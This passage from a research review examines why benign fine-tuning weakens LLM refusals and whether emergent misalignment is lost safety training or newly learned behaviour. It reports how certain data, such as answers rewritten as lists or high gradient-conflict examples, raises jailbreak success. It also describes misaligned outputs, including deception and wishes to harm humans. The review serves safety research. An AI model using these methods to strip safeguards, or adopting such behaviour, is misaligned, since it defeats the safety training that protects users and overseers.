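Many proposed defences assume that safety occupies a part of the weights or activations that training could avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. They found the strongest directions in the weight change from the base model to the safety-trained one. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics or on harmful examples and kept only the part of the update along those directions.

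The update from training on harmful data was no more concentrated in these directions than the update from training on mathematics. Keeping the strongest directions preserved more of both the improvement in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness than keeping the same number of random ones. When the training data mixed mathematics with 20% harmful examples, removing the strongest directions reduced both effects together. The results were similar when the researchers started from a model trained only on safe answers, which makes it less likely that instruction tuning had obscured a safety-specific region.

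To compare updates without choosing a safety region in advance, they measured the overlap between the main directions of two updates, $V$ and $W$:

$$\mathrm{MSO}(V,W)=\frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)} .$$

The columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are the $k_V$ and $k_W$ main directions, respectively. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. The largest overlap was between the updates from mathematics and harmful data in the ordinary safety-trained models, and between those from mathematics and safety training in the models trained only on safe answers.

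*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* bases its argument about curvature on updates that start at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions. If mathematics and safety training already use many of the same directions, fine-tuning on mathematics could damage refusal directly, without curvature bending the updates toward those directions. That overlap would conflict with the paper's starting point, though not exactly, because the two studies define their directions differently, one from a weight update and the other from the Fisher matrix.

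These results are easier to reconcile with the finding that 3% of the weights matter specifically for safety. Wei and colleagues excluded weights that were important for ordinary instructions, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues examined the strongest directions of the whole update. A model could have some weights that matter mainly for refusal even if safety training mostly changed weights that it also uses for other tasks.

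Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the overlap test on activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set. The researchers conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but their measure doesn't support that conclusion. If harmful requests were at $+1$ and harmless ones at $-1$ on the same line, both groups would span that line, so their overlap would be 1, yet a cut-off at zero would separate them perfectly. The refusal direction is likewise a difference in position along an axis that all requests share. The experiment is evidence against a region of activation space that only harmful requests use, but the refusal direction doesn't require such a region.

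### From distance to position

A model refuses when a request produces, just before the answer, an internal state that the remaining layers turn into a refusal. In the version of the drift claim that the evidence still supports, fine-tuning makes a model less safe when it moves harmful requests out of such states. Two different interventions support this version. Both the penalty on edits inside the refusal region and the anchoring of final activations held the relevant activations in place during training, and the models largely kept refusing. How far a model moves and how much its refusal direction rotates are not reliable signs of whether it has become less safe.

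But this version comes close to restating the problem, because any model that stops refusing must have a different internal state before its first word. An explanation also has to account for why training on mathematics should move harmful requests away from refusal rather than in some neutral direction. Curvature is one possible reason, but nobody has measured whether it moves them away from refusal. The common shift that Palit and colleagues found for facts is a simpler candidate, since every answer in a benign dataset complies with the request.

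Researchers could test this by splitting the change in a benignly fine-tuned model's activations into the part along the original refusal direction and the rest, then undoing each part separately. If undoing the first part restored refusals without making the model refuse harmless requests, and undoing the second did not, movement along that direction would be a cause of the lost safety. This still wouldn't explain emergent misalignment, because the insecure-code model kept most of its refusals. Its malicious behavior would have to come from movement along other directions, such as those researchers have linked to personas.

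## Why do some harmless datasets damage safety more than others?

Some harmless datasets barely affect a model's refusals, while others do as much damage as openly harmful data. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on two sets of 100 examples from Alpaca. The model complied with 66.5% of harmful requests after training on one set and 3.8% after training on the other. A good explanation of why fine-tuning weakens refusals should predict which examples do the damage.

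### Gradient conflict

The approximation used for forgetting predicts that a training step on a harmless example, such as one about saving money, makes a harmful answer more likely if the gradients for the example and the answer point in similar directions. Researchers call this gradient conflict because the step works against the earlier safety training.

He and colleagues took ten harmful requests as a reference and paired each with both a harmful answer and a refusal. They then scored every harmless example $z$ by

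$$s(z)=g(z)\cdot\left(\bar g_{\text{harm}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}}\right),$$

where $g(z)$ is the example's gradient, rescaled so that short answers don't dominate. The other two terms are the average gradients for the harmful answers and the refusals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training on 100 examples, averaged over five runs. Only responses with the top harmfulness score from a GPT-3.5 judge count as successes.

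| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest score | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Most similar to harmful answers, ignoring refusals | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Least similar to harmful answers, ignoring refusals | 53.1% | 47.9% |

The highest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave an attack success rate of 65.8%. The score predicted damage less well on Dolly, where even the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than random ones, though results varied considerably between runs.

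The last two rows are evidence against the simplest version of gradient conflict. Similarity to harmful answers alone did not predict damage on Alpaca, and on Dolly it predicted the reverse of what happened. Subtracting the refusal term probably helps because both terms use the same ten requests. A training step that raises the likelihood of harmful answers and refusals equally need not change which one the model gives. The full score roughly measures how far a step shifts the model from refusing to complying, which seems to matter more than similarity to harmful answers.

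He et al. also ranked examples by how closely their activations resembled those of harmful examples. This worked even better on Alpaca, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 71.0%, but worse on Dolly, with 31.8%. It failed on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, where the 100 most similar examples gave an ASR of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 least similar.

### Lists and arithmetic

Many of the most damaging examples had a similar format. Of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 45 asked for a list. When the ten reference requests concerned hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions. Training on 100 randomly chosen list examples gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 mathematics examples gave 56.3%.

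The most informative test changed only the layout of the training answers. He et al. took random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. This raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. The result fits the finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal usually opens with "I", and training on lists makes the model more likely to open with "1." instead. The result fits less well with the idea that fine-tuning overwrites what the model knows about harm, because a change of layout should hardly affect that knowledge. Some of the test requests ask for step-by-step instructions or a tutorial, which suit a list, so the effect might be smaller on other requests.

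Gradient similarity explains only part of this pattern. The average cosine similarity with harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. The positive values for lists and GSM8K fit this explanation, but 100 random GSM8K problems gave an ASR of 41.0%, about the same as lists, even though their similarity was only a fifth as large.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, selected damaging examples without measuring their similarity to harmful data. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the model's activations and drew 100 examples from a cluster of list-style questions. These did 15.7% more damage than the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues suggest that the model overfits when its training examples are too alike. The rewritten lists covered whatever subjects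 the random selection contained, so the examples don't need to share a subject for this to happen.

### Overlap with the safety data

A new dataset can also resemble the examples that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals more when there is this similarity. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did their own instruction tuning and safety training on Llama-2 base models. For each later task, they chose the 5,000 safety examples whose activations were most similar to the task's, the 5,000 least similar, or 5,000 at random. The table gives the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a dataset of summarised conversations.

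| Model and later task | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Safety training on dissimilar data held up better in all four comparisons, but the differences are small. Part of the largest difference existed before the later fine-tuning, when the 13B models averaged 16.7% harmful responses across tasks after training on the most similar safety data and 10.3% after training on the least similar. When the later fine-tuning used 100 harmful examples, the order reversed for the 7B model, with 67.0% harmful responses for the most similar safety data and 69.7% for the least similar.

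The amount of safety data mattered at least as much as which examples were chosen. A 7B model trained on the whole safety set, about 7,800 examples, gave harmful responses 32.3% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.7% after fine-tuning on SAMSum. Both rates were lower than with any of the 5,000-example subsets tested.

Palit and colleagues found a shared shift for facts that grows with the overlap between inputs. Such a shift should push the model further towards complying with harmful requests when a new task resembles the safety examples but always rewards a helpful answer.

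### Damage without conflict?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples weakened its refusals by a similar amount whether the examples were chosen at random, for high gradient conflict or for low gradient conflict. This suggests that gradient conflict isn't necessary for the damage. Guo and colleagues argue from this result that generic drift from fine-tuning is enough to disrupt the route to refusal.

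Their published figures support a weaker claim. They cover only random and low-conflict sets, for three versions of the model and two ways of ranking examples. In five of the six comparisons, the attack success rate (ASR) was 9 to 29 percentage points lower after the low-conflict set than after the random one. For the standard model, the ASR was 76.2% after random examples and 52.7% after low-conflict examples chosen with a ranking based on He and colleagues' work. Conflict therefore seems to affect how much safety a model loses, but the ASR was still at least 52% after every low-conflict set.

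That ranking also has a problem because, as Guo and colleagues describe it, it compares each example's gradient with a harmful reference without subtracting a refusal term. This version had failed for He and colleagues, whose least similar Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 53.1%. So Guo and colleagues' "low-conflict" examples may have pushed the model away from refusing as strongly as many others. Their second ranking instead looks for examples with outlying gradients, but it also left the ASR above 60%.

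Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared several rankings more thoroughly. For each ranking, they formed five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. A ranking succeeds if the attack success rate (ASR) falls steadily from the first group to the last. The two-sided gradient ranking of He and colleagues succeeded in only one of six combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the model fine-tuned on the top group had an ASR of 3.5%, compared with 38.7% for the middle group.

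Their own score uses reference directions from whole training runs instead of ten examples. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful data and gave another copy further safety training, then recorded how far and in what direction each copy's weights moved. A harmless example scores high if a training step on it moves the weights more towards the harmful copy than towards the safer one. For Llama-3.1-8B and Alpaca, the five groups gave attack success rates of 65.8%, 27.3%, 25.5%, 9.6% and 0.4%. The score ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings. In the one setting where they tested removing either reference direction, the groups were no longer ranked correctly. Gradient conflict can therefore predict damage well if the measure compares a harmful direction with a safe one.

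Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. This is weaker evidence of a cause, because they obtained the harmful direction by training on example answers, as in ordinary fine-tuning, but the safety direction by training on preferences between answers. Some of the movement in the harmful direction may therefore be common to any training on example answers. Ponkshe and colleagues had likewise found that weight updates from training on mathematics overlap with those from training on harmful data.

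### Replacing refusals with answers

*Safety Offset Learning*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, examines how the model responds to the training requests before fine-tuning. In harmful fine-tuning, a model learns to answer requests it used to refuse. A harmless dataset can teach the same change if the model at first wrongly refuses some of its requests, perhaps because they sound dangerous, and the dataset pairs them with helpful answers. In what the researchers call safety offset learning, the model learns to suppress its refusals of harmless requests, and this change carries over to harmful ones.

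They argue that this happens only if the model refuses many of the training requests at first and cannot fit the new answers by learning to ignore some superficial cue. To test this, they added alarming words to harmless requests but kept the original answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version and measured how often it complied with 520 harmful requests.

| Position of the added words | Training requests refused at first | Later ASR |
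|---|---|---|
| Together at the start | 100% | 17% |
| Together at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Scattered through the request | 91% | 69% |
| Scattered, but fewer words | 33% | 11% |

The second and third rows use the same words and answers, and the model initially refused nearly the same number of requests in each case. Yet the later ASR was about fourteen times as high when the words were scattered. Wang, Hu and colleagues explain that a model can learn to ignore words that always appear in the same place without changing how it responds to danger in general. It can't learn that rule when the words are scattered, so it has to become less likely to refuse. Across all nine conditions they tried, initial refusal barely predicted later compliance (rank correlation 0.10).

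Each condition had only one training run. In He and colleagues' experiments, standard deviations between runs sometimes exceeded 17 points, so small differences in the table are unreliable. The 64-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers have no independent way to measure whether a dataset offers a shortcut. If the model had only learned to ignore words at the end of a request, it should still refuse harmless requests with the same words scattered through them.

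Another experiment varied the size of the change but kept the answers the same. The researchers made four versions of the same 100 harmless requests. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in these versions. After training on each version, its average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 after training on the original requests. The researchers again did only one run per version, but harmfulness rose with the initial refusal rate, which fits the theory.

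Wang, Hu and colleagues used a control to test whether the damage came from training the model to answer requests it tended to refuse. They kept those requests but changed the target answers to refusals, expecting safety to survive. The model stopped complying with harmful requests, but it also refused every harmless test request when all the target refusals were identical, and 66.5% of them when the refusals varied. Because the model refused so many harmless requests, the control couldn't isolate the cause, and the researchers treat the question as unresolved.

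Safety offset learning also doesn't explain why lists are damaging. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues identified as most damaging. Training had almost no refusals to replace, so any damage from those examples must come from something else, such as a general shift in how answers begin.

### Modest harm or collapse?

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that training on ordinary benign data did little harm to safety, while Guo and colleagues saw safety collapse. Both groups trained the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, so neither the model nor its earlier safety training explains the difference. Guo and colleagues also saw safety collapse in versions of the model with extra safety training.

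| | Modest harm (Wang, Hu) | Collapse (Guo) | LoRA comparison (Guo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Weights trained | LoRA, rank 8, in part of each attention block | all | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Updates | 300 | 25 | about 20 |
| Result | average harmfulness 1.01 → 1.13 | ASR 6.2% → 75.4% | ASR 6.2% → 2.4% |

The two groups report different measures, but a collapse in safety would still show up in the first column. The average score there was 1.13 on a scale that starts at 1, so at most about 3% of the responses could have scored 5. The 1.13 average comes from AdvBench, a set of 520 blunt harmful requests, and the averages on two other sets were higher, at 1.69 and 1.36.

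The training method explains much more. With LoRA, Guo and colleagues also saw no loss of safety in the standard model after 100 examples, although the Llama versions with extra safety training became less safe. Training all the weights at their learning rate lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, compared with 68.2% after LoRA. Training all the weights does not always damage safety so severely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights at a tenth of that learning rate, and even their riskiest group of examples led to an attack success rate of only 10.7%.

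LoRA does not guarantee safety either. Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs reached an ASR of 44.8% with 5,000 examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on five groups of Alpaca data, for roughly 1,250 updates each, and the average ASR was about 26%. The modest harm in the first column may therefore depend on short training that changed few parts of the model. Training length alone probably does not explain the higher ASRs, because Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller Llama on ordinary Alpaca data for 1,000 updates and its ASR was only 4%.

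Differences in measurement matter more when the training is the same. He and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as Guo and colleagues. Their attack success rate was 25.9%, compared with 76.2% for random examples in Guo and colleagues' subset test. The two studies used slightly different versions of the model, different test requests and different definitions of success. He and colleagues counted only responses with the top harmfulness score, while Guo and colleagues counted every response that their judge considered unsafe.

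Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the choice of judge can change the direction of a result. When they trained a small Llama model on Alpaca, its responses became less harmful from the first epoch to the fifth according to one judge, but the model became more compliant according to another. In their experiments, harmfulness tended to rise in the first two epochs and then fall, so the same dataset could look more dangerous if training stopped early.

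The strength of the training may also affect how much the choice of examples matters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR ranged from 0.4% to 65.8% across groups of Alpaca examples under LoRA. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, even their least damaging set gave an ASR of 52.7%. The rankings also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Stronger training may make a model stop refusing with almost any data, while weaker training may do so only with examples that push the model away from refusing.

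## Is emergent misalignment lost safety training or newly learned behaviour?

A model that has lost its refusals answers harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless requests. Losing safety training could still cause both. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training, so that the model reverts towards its pretrained version, and that it doesn't teach the model anything malicious.

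### The case for reversion

Pretraining text contains threats, cruelty and reckless advice on every subject, and a base model can produce similar text. Later training makes such output unlikely on all subjects. If fine-tuning on insecure code weakens this general restraint, harmful answers should appear on many subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. This would explain the breadth of emergent misalignment without assuming that a model can learn from Python code to call for enslaving humans.

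The hypothesis that fine-tuning removes safety training is also consistent with the insecure-code model still refusing some requests. Safety training shapes a model's general manner as well as its refusals, and fine-tuning might weaken its effect on manner first.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model (trained to follow instructions), and the instruct model after further fine-tuning on insecure code.

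#### Output probabilities

The first test used a harmful answer to a harmless question. A user grants the model one wish, and the answer expresses a wish to kill dangerous humans. The log-probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The instruct model gave this answer a low probability, while the base and insecure-code models gave it higher probabilities that were very similar to each other. After the words "I wish I could", the instruct model strongly favoured continuations such as "help". The other two models spread their predictions across a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

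Two models can assign similar probabilities to a text for different reasons. Giordani's larger comparison suggests that the similarity here has little to do with harm. The table shows average log-probabilities for 400 answers from each dataset. Values closer to zero mean more probable answers.

| Answers | Instruct | Base | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers to general questions | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |
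| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 |
| Ordinary code | −91.1 | −57.8 | −39.3 |
| Insecure code | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 |
| Answers to harmful requests | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |

Longer answers have lower total log-probabilities, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. In every row, the instruct model assigns the lowest probability, even to truthful answers. Its log-probability was 80% further from zero than the base model's for truthful answers, but only 37% further for answers to harmful requests. If log-probability measured alignment, the gap should have been larger for answers to harmful requests.

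A likelier reason is that instruction tuning makes a model strongly favour certain wording, so it assigns low probability to text by any other writer. The instruct model's next-token predictions were also the least uncertain on every dataset. Training on insecure code seems to have weakened this preference for certain wording, which is a kind of reversion, but in style at least as much as in safety.

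A better test would compare a harmful and a decent answer to the same question, in similar wording. A looser style should make both answers more likely, while lost alignment should make the harmful one more likely relative to the decent one. Betley and colleagues ran a similar test on the same instruct model, tracking the log-probability of misaligned options in multiple-choice questions during fine-tuning. This log-probability changed rapidly for about 40 steps, whether the training code was secure or insecure. It then kept rising with insecure code but levelled off or fell with secure code. The early change may be a general effect of fine-tuning, but the later divergence must come from something specific to the insecure code.

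#### Gradients

Giordani next compared the insecure-code data with the educational version, in which users ask for the same vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose. For 400 examples of each, Giordani computed the gradient of the instruct model's loss with respect to the weights of its last attention output layer. Gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. Giordani concluded that training on the same code could push the model in opposite directions, depending on the user's request.

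However, the calculation subtracts the average of all the gradients before comparing them, which can make similar gradients look opposed. For example, the gradients $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so training on either changes the model in nearly the same way. Subtracting their average, $(10,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which have a cosine similarity of −1. Any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts could produce this pattern, and Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the datasets might explain the result.

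The test also compares the two datasets only with each other. To erode safety training, fine-tuning on insecure code would have to move the weights against the change that turned the base model into the instruct model, and the test didn't measure whether it does.

#### Activations

The activation test comes closer to measuring reversion. At each layer $\ell$, Giordani averaged the activations over the first 64 tokens of the insecure-code answers and defined an "alignment direction" as

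$$v_\ell=\mu_\ell^{\text{instruct}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{base}},$$

then measured how far along it each model's activations lay. The insecure-code model stayed close to the instruct model in the early layers but drifted towards the base model from about layer 30.

This is evidence that some effects of instruction tuning weakened. But $v_\ell$ contains everything that instruction tuning changed, including style and format, and the drift was similar on ordinary code and truthful answers. The measure also ignores movement in other directions. Suppose the instruct model is 10 km east of the base model on a map, and fine-tuning moves it to a point 6 km east and 20 km north of the base model. The measure would show only that it moved 4 km back towards the base model, although it is now more than 20 km from both the base model and the original instruct model.

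In the last test, Giordani looked for directions shared by different kinds of harm. For each dataset, Giordani used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the instruct and base models' activations differed. The second direction for insecure code closely matched the first for answers to harmful requests. When refusals replaced the harmful answers, the strongest match had the opposite sign, which Giordani took as evidence that the direction governs alignment. But the decomposition doesn't determine a direction's sign, so $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid. Without a separate step to fix the sign, the reversal isn't evidence for that claim, and the direction matches both refusals and harmful answers.

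None of these tests included a model trained on secure code. Such a model gives almost no misaligned answers, so if it drifted towards the base model in the same way, the drift could not explain emergent misalignment.

### Refusal and misalignment can come apart

If emergent misalignment were a more advanced stage of losing refusals, a model that had lost nearly all its refusals should be badly misaligned. Betley and colleagues tested this with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These jailbroken models complied, but did not show the same broad misalignment on harmless questions. The insecure-code models mostly refused harmful requests, yet showed broad misalignment on harmless questions.

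Losing refusals is therefore not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and a model can become misaligned while keeping most of its refusals. This means the two effects can't be different degrees of a single loss of safety. Giordani's broader hypothesis could still be true, because jailbreak training might remove refusals but leave the rest of a model's training intact, while fine-tuning on insecure code might weaken the rest.

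*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports part of the same separation with different data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and it began giving misaligned answers to the eight questions from the insecure-code study. But they found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly changes answers to benign questions and leaves answers to harmful ones largely unchanged.

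### Models with no safety training to lose

A more direct way to test the erosion hypothesis is to start with a model that never had the safety training that fine-tuning supposedly erodes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had access to such a model at OpenAI, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. Its training left out examples of refusing safety-related requests, then rewarded it for answering every request.

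Before any further fine-tuning, this model had a misalignment rate of 7% on 44 questions. Its bad answers fell into a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general malice. This comes close to directly measuring how GPT-4o behaves without its safety training. If emergent misalignment were only the loss of that training, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code should have produced a similar model.

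The researchers then fine-tuned the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Both versions became broadly misaligned, to similar degrees. Correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on losing safety training, at least in GPT-4o.

Safety training did make a difference under reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. When the researchers rewarded versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when the model generates its own training examples. Safety training may protect a model, but this result does not show that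 losing it causes the misalignment. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused some kinds of request.

Base models provide stronger evidence against reversion than helpful-only models, which have still learned to be polite, useful assistants and could be losing that training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on secure or insecure code. The resulting models answered every question with code, so the researchers placed each question inside a small web application for the model to complete. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike those trained on secure code. In this setting, they were also more misaligned than instruct models trained on the same insecure code.

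The rates of misalignment are uncertain because some answers counted as misaligned only show the insecure coding the model had learned. A typical answer of this kind might list kind things to do as ruler of the world but include a command that deletes every file on a computer. To exclude such cases, the researchers raised the coherence cut-off from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something worse. Some answers can still be hard to classify, such as a script that displayed "join my cult", which counts both as a security hole and as misalignment.

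The result shows that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on instruction tuning or safety training after pretraining. It doesn't show exactly how much training on insecure code increased misalignment over the original base model, because the comparison was with base models trained on secure code, which may have made them behave better. Also, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that pretrained Qwen models already refuse some requests, and suspect that these models had been through partial safety training.

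If fine-tuning simply returned a model to its pretrained state, its answer to each question should resemble the pretrained model's. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared harmlessness scores for Qwen models on three sets of questions, the largest with 1,414. The pretrained and fine-tuned models' scores usually had different averages and spreads, which is evidence against a full reversion. The scores also showed signs of a positive correlation, so pretraining may influence which questions get harmful answers. But some questions probably draw harmful answers from any model, which would be enough to produce a correlation.

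Erosion of safety training may still contribute in some cases. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on benign text written by people. That text contained no bad advice to imitate, so a partial breakdown of earlier training is a natural explanation. The misalignment after training on incorrect advice was much broader and didn't depend on incoherence.

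### Do the two effects share weights?

Two separate behaviours can still depend on some of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues proposed such a connection in 2026, but their revised paper, which has a new title, reaches a different conclusion. In an earlier abstract of the work, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, they proposed that safety training compresses the ability to produce harmful content into a small set of weights, so fine-tuning that engages those weights in one field could cause harm in every field. They said that this compression "explains emergent misalignment".

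The researchers scored each weight much as Wei and colleagues did for refusals, but they used harmful answers and kept the sign of the score. A strongly negative score means that the weight helps the model produce those answers. They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary instructions.

The researchers removed only about one weight in 100,000 to 200,000. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average harmfulness of answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Removing weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The model mostly kept its general abilities, although it became more cautious and followed instructions less well.

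Refusing and producing harmful answers depended on largely different weights, and removing the weights for one left the model able to do the other. Refusal also depended on a narrower part of the network. Removing the refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers had as much effect as removing them from every layer, but removing the weights for harmful answers from so few consecutive layers had less effect than removing them all.

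To study emergent misalignment, the researchers used models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They identified weights that supported the bad advice, removed them from the original model and then fine-tuned it on bad advice. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. In most cases, removing weights found with one kind of advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another, so the spread of misalignment seems to depend partly on shared weights.

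Removing the weights for answering harmful requests before fine-tuning did not reduce emergent misalignment, and neither did removing random weights. Orgad and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests are distinct problems. Different forms of emergent misalignment may share a set of weights, but they do not share it with compliance.

This evidence is strong but not final, because fine-tuning can rebuild what pruning removes. Training on 30 harmful examples restored much of a pruned model's ability to answer harmful requests. Training on bad advice might have restored it too, in which case the pruned weights could have mattered even though removing them had no effect. However, the same kind of fine-tuning didn't fully undo the removal of the weights for emergent misalignment. The method also leaves in place weights that matter for ordinary instructions,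 so it can't detect a connection that depends on them.

There is some evidence from activations that emergent misalignment overlaps with failures to refuse. The feature that OpenAI's researchers found most effective for controlling emergent misalignment is also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a character. This links emergent misalignment to one way of getting past refusals, but it doesn't show a link to the loss of refusals after training on mathematics.

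### What fast recovery can show

How easily a misaligned model recovers might indicate whether it lost its safety training or learned a new behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment rate on the 44 questions was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice.

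Such a fast recovery makes it unlikely that training on insecure code had erased the model's good behaviour, since training on health advice could hardly have retaught it how to answer questions about ruling the world. But the recovery is still consistent with both explanations. Further training might lead the model to use its earlier safety training again, or it might weaken a newly learned tendency to give harmful answers.

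The kind of data that removed emergent misalignment is more informative. Fine-tuning on secure code or health advice worked, even though these benign datasets contain no refusals and benign fine-tuning often makes models refuse less. If emergent misalignment and reduced refusal were the same loss of safety training, more benign training should not repair one while causing the other. Tracking how often a single model refuses harmful requests as it recovers from emergent misalignment would test whether the two effects differ.

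On a broader set of questions, some misaligned behaviours had also not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Training on health advice seems to have suppressed the spread of misalignment to other subjects while leaving more of the tendency to write insecure code in place.

Rao and colleagues found a reason to be careful with results like these. They trained their model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. In the second phase, the misalignment rate on the eight questions fell sharply within 40 examples, and it stayed low when the risky advice returned, as if the safe advice had made the model resistant.

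But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and training on risky advice could misalign the model again. The model may have learned to give bad advice in short answers, in which case training it to write long ones could have stopped the bad advice without changing much else.

This artefact doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which involved another model and other data. But health advice differs from Python code in length, format and subject as well as in being correct, so the same concern applies. It applies less to the secure-code result, since both kinds of code answered similar programming requests. Neither experiment is good evidence that emergent misalignment is always shallow or that brief fine-tuning on safe data will reliably remove it.

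### Measuring refusal and misalignment separately

Most of these comparisons use a single misalignment rate, which can hide differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more detailed benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items for eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, false statements and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It measures refusal, coherence and capability separately, and excludes test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data.

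For each behaviour, the benchmark compares the rate before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$:

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

The shift is the share of the possible increase that occurred, so a rise in deception from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The table shows averages over the datasets, with changes in refusal, capability and coherence in percentage points.

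| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Refusal | Capability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.3 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −4.1 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | −2.8 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
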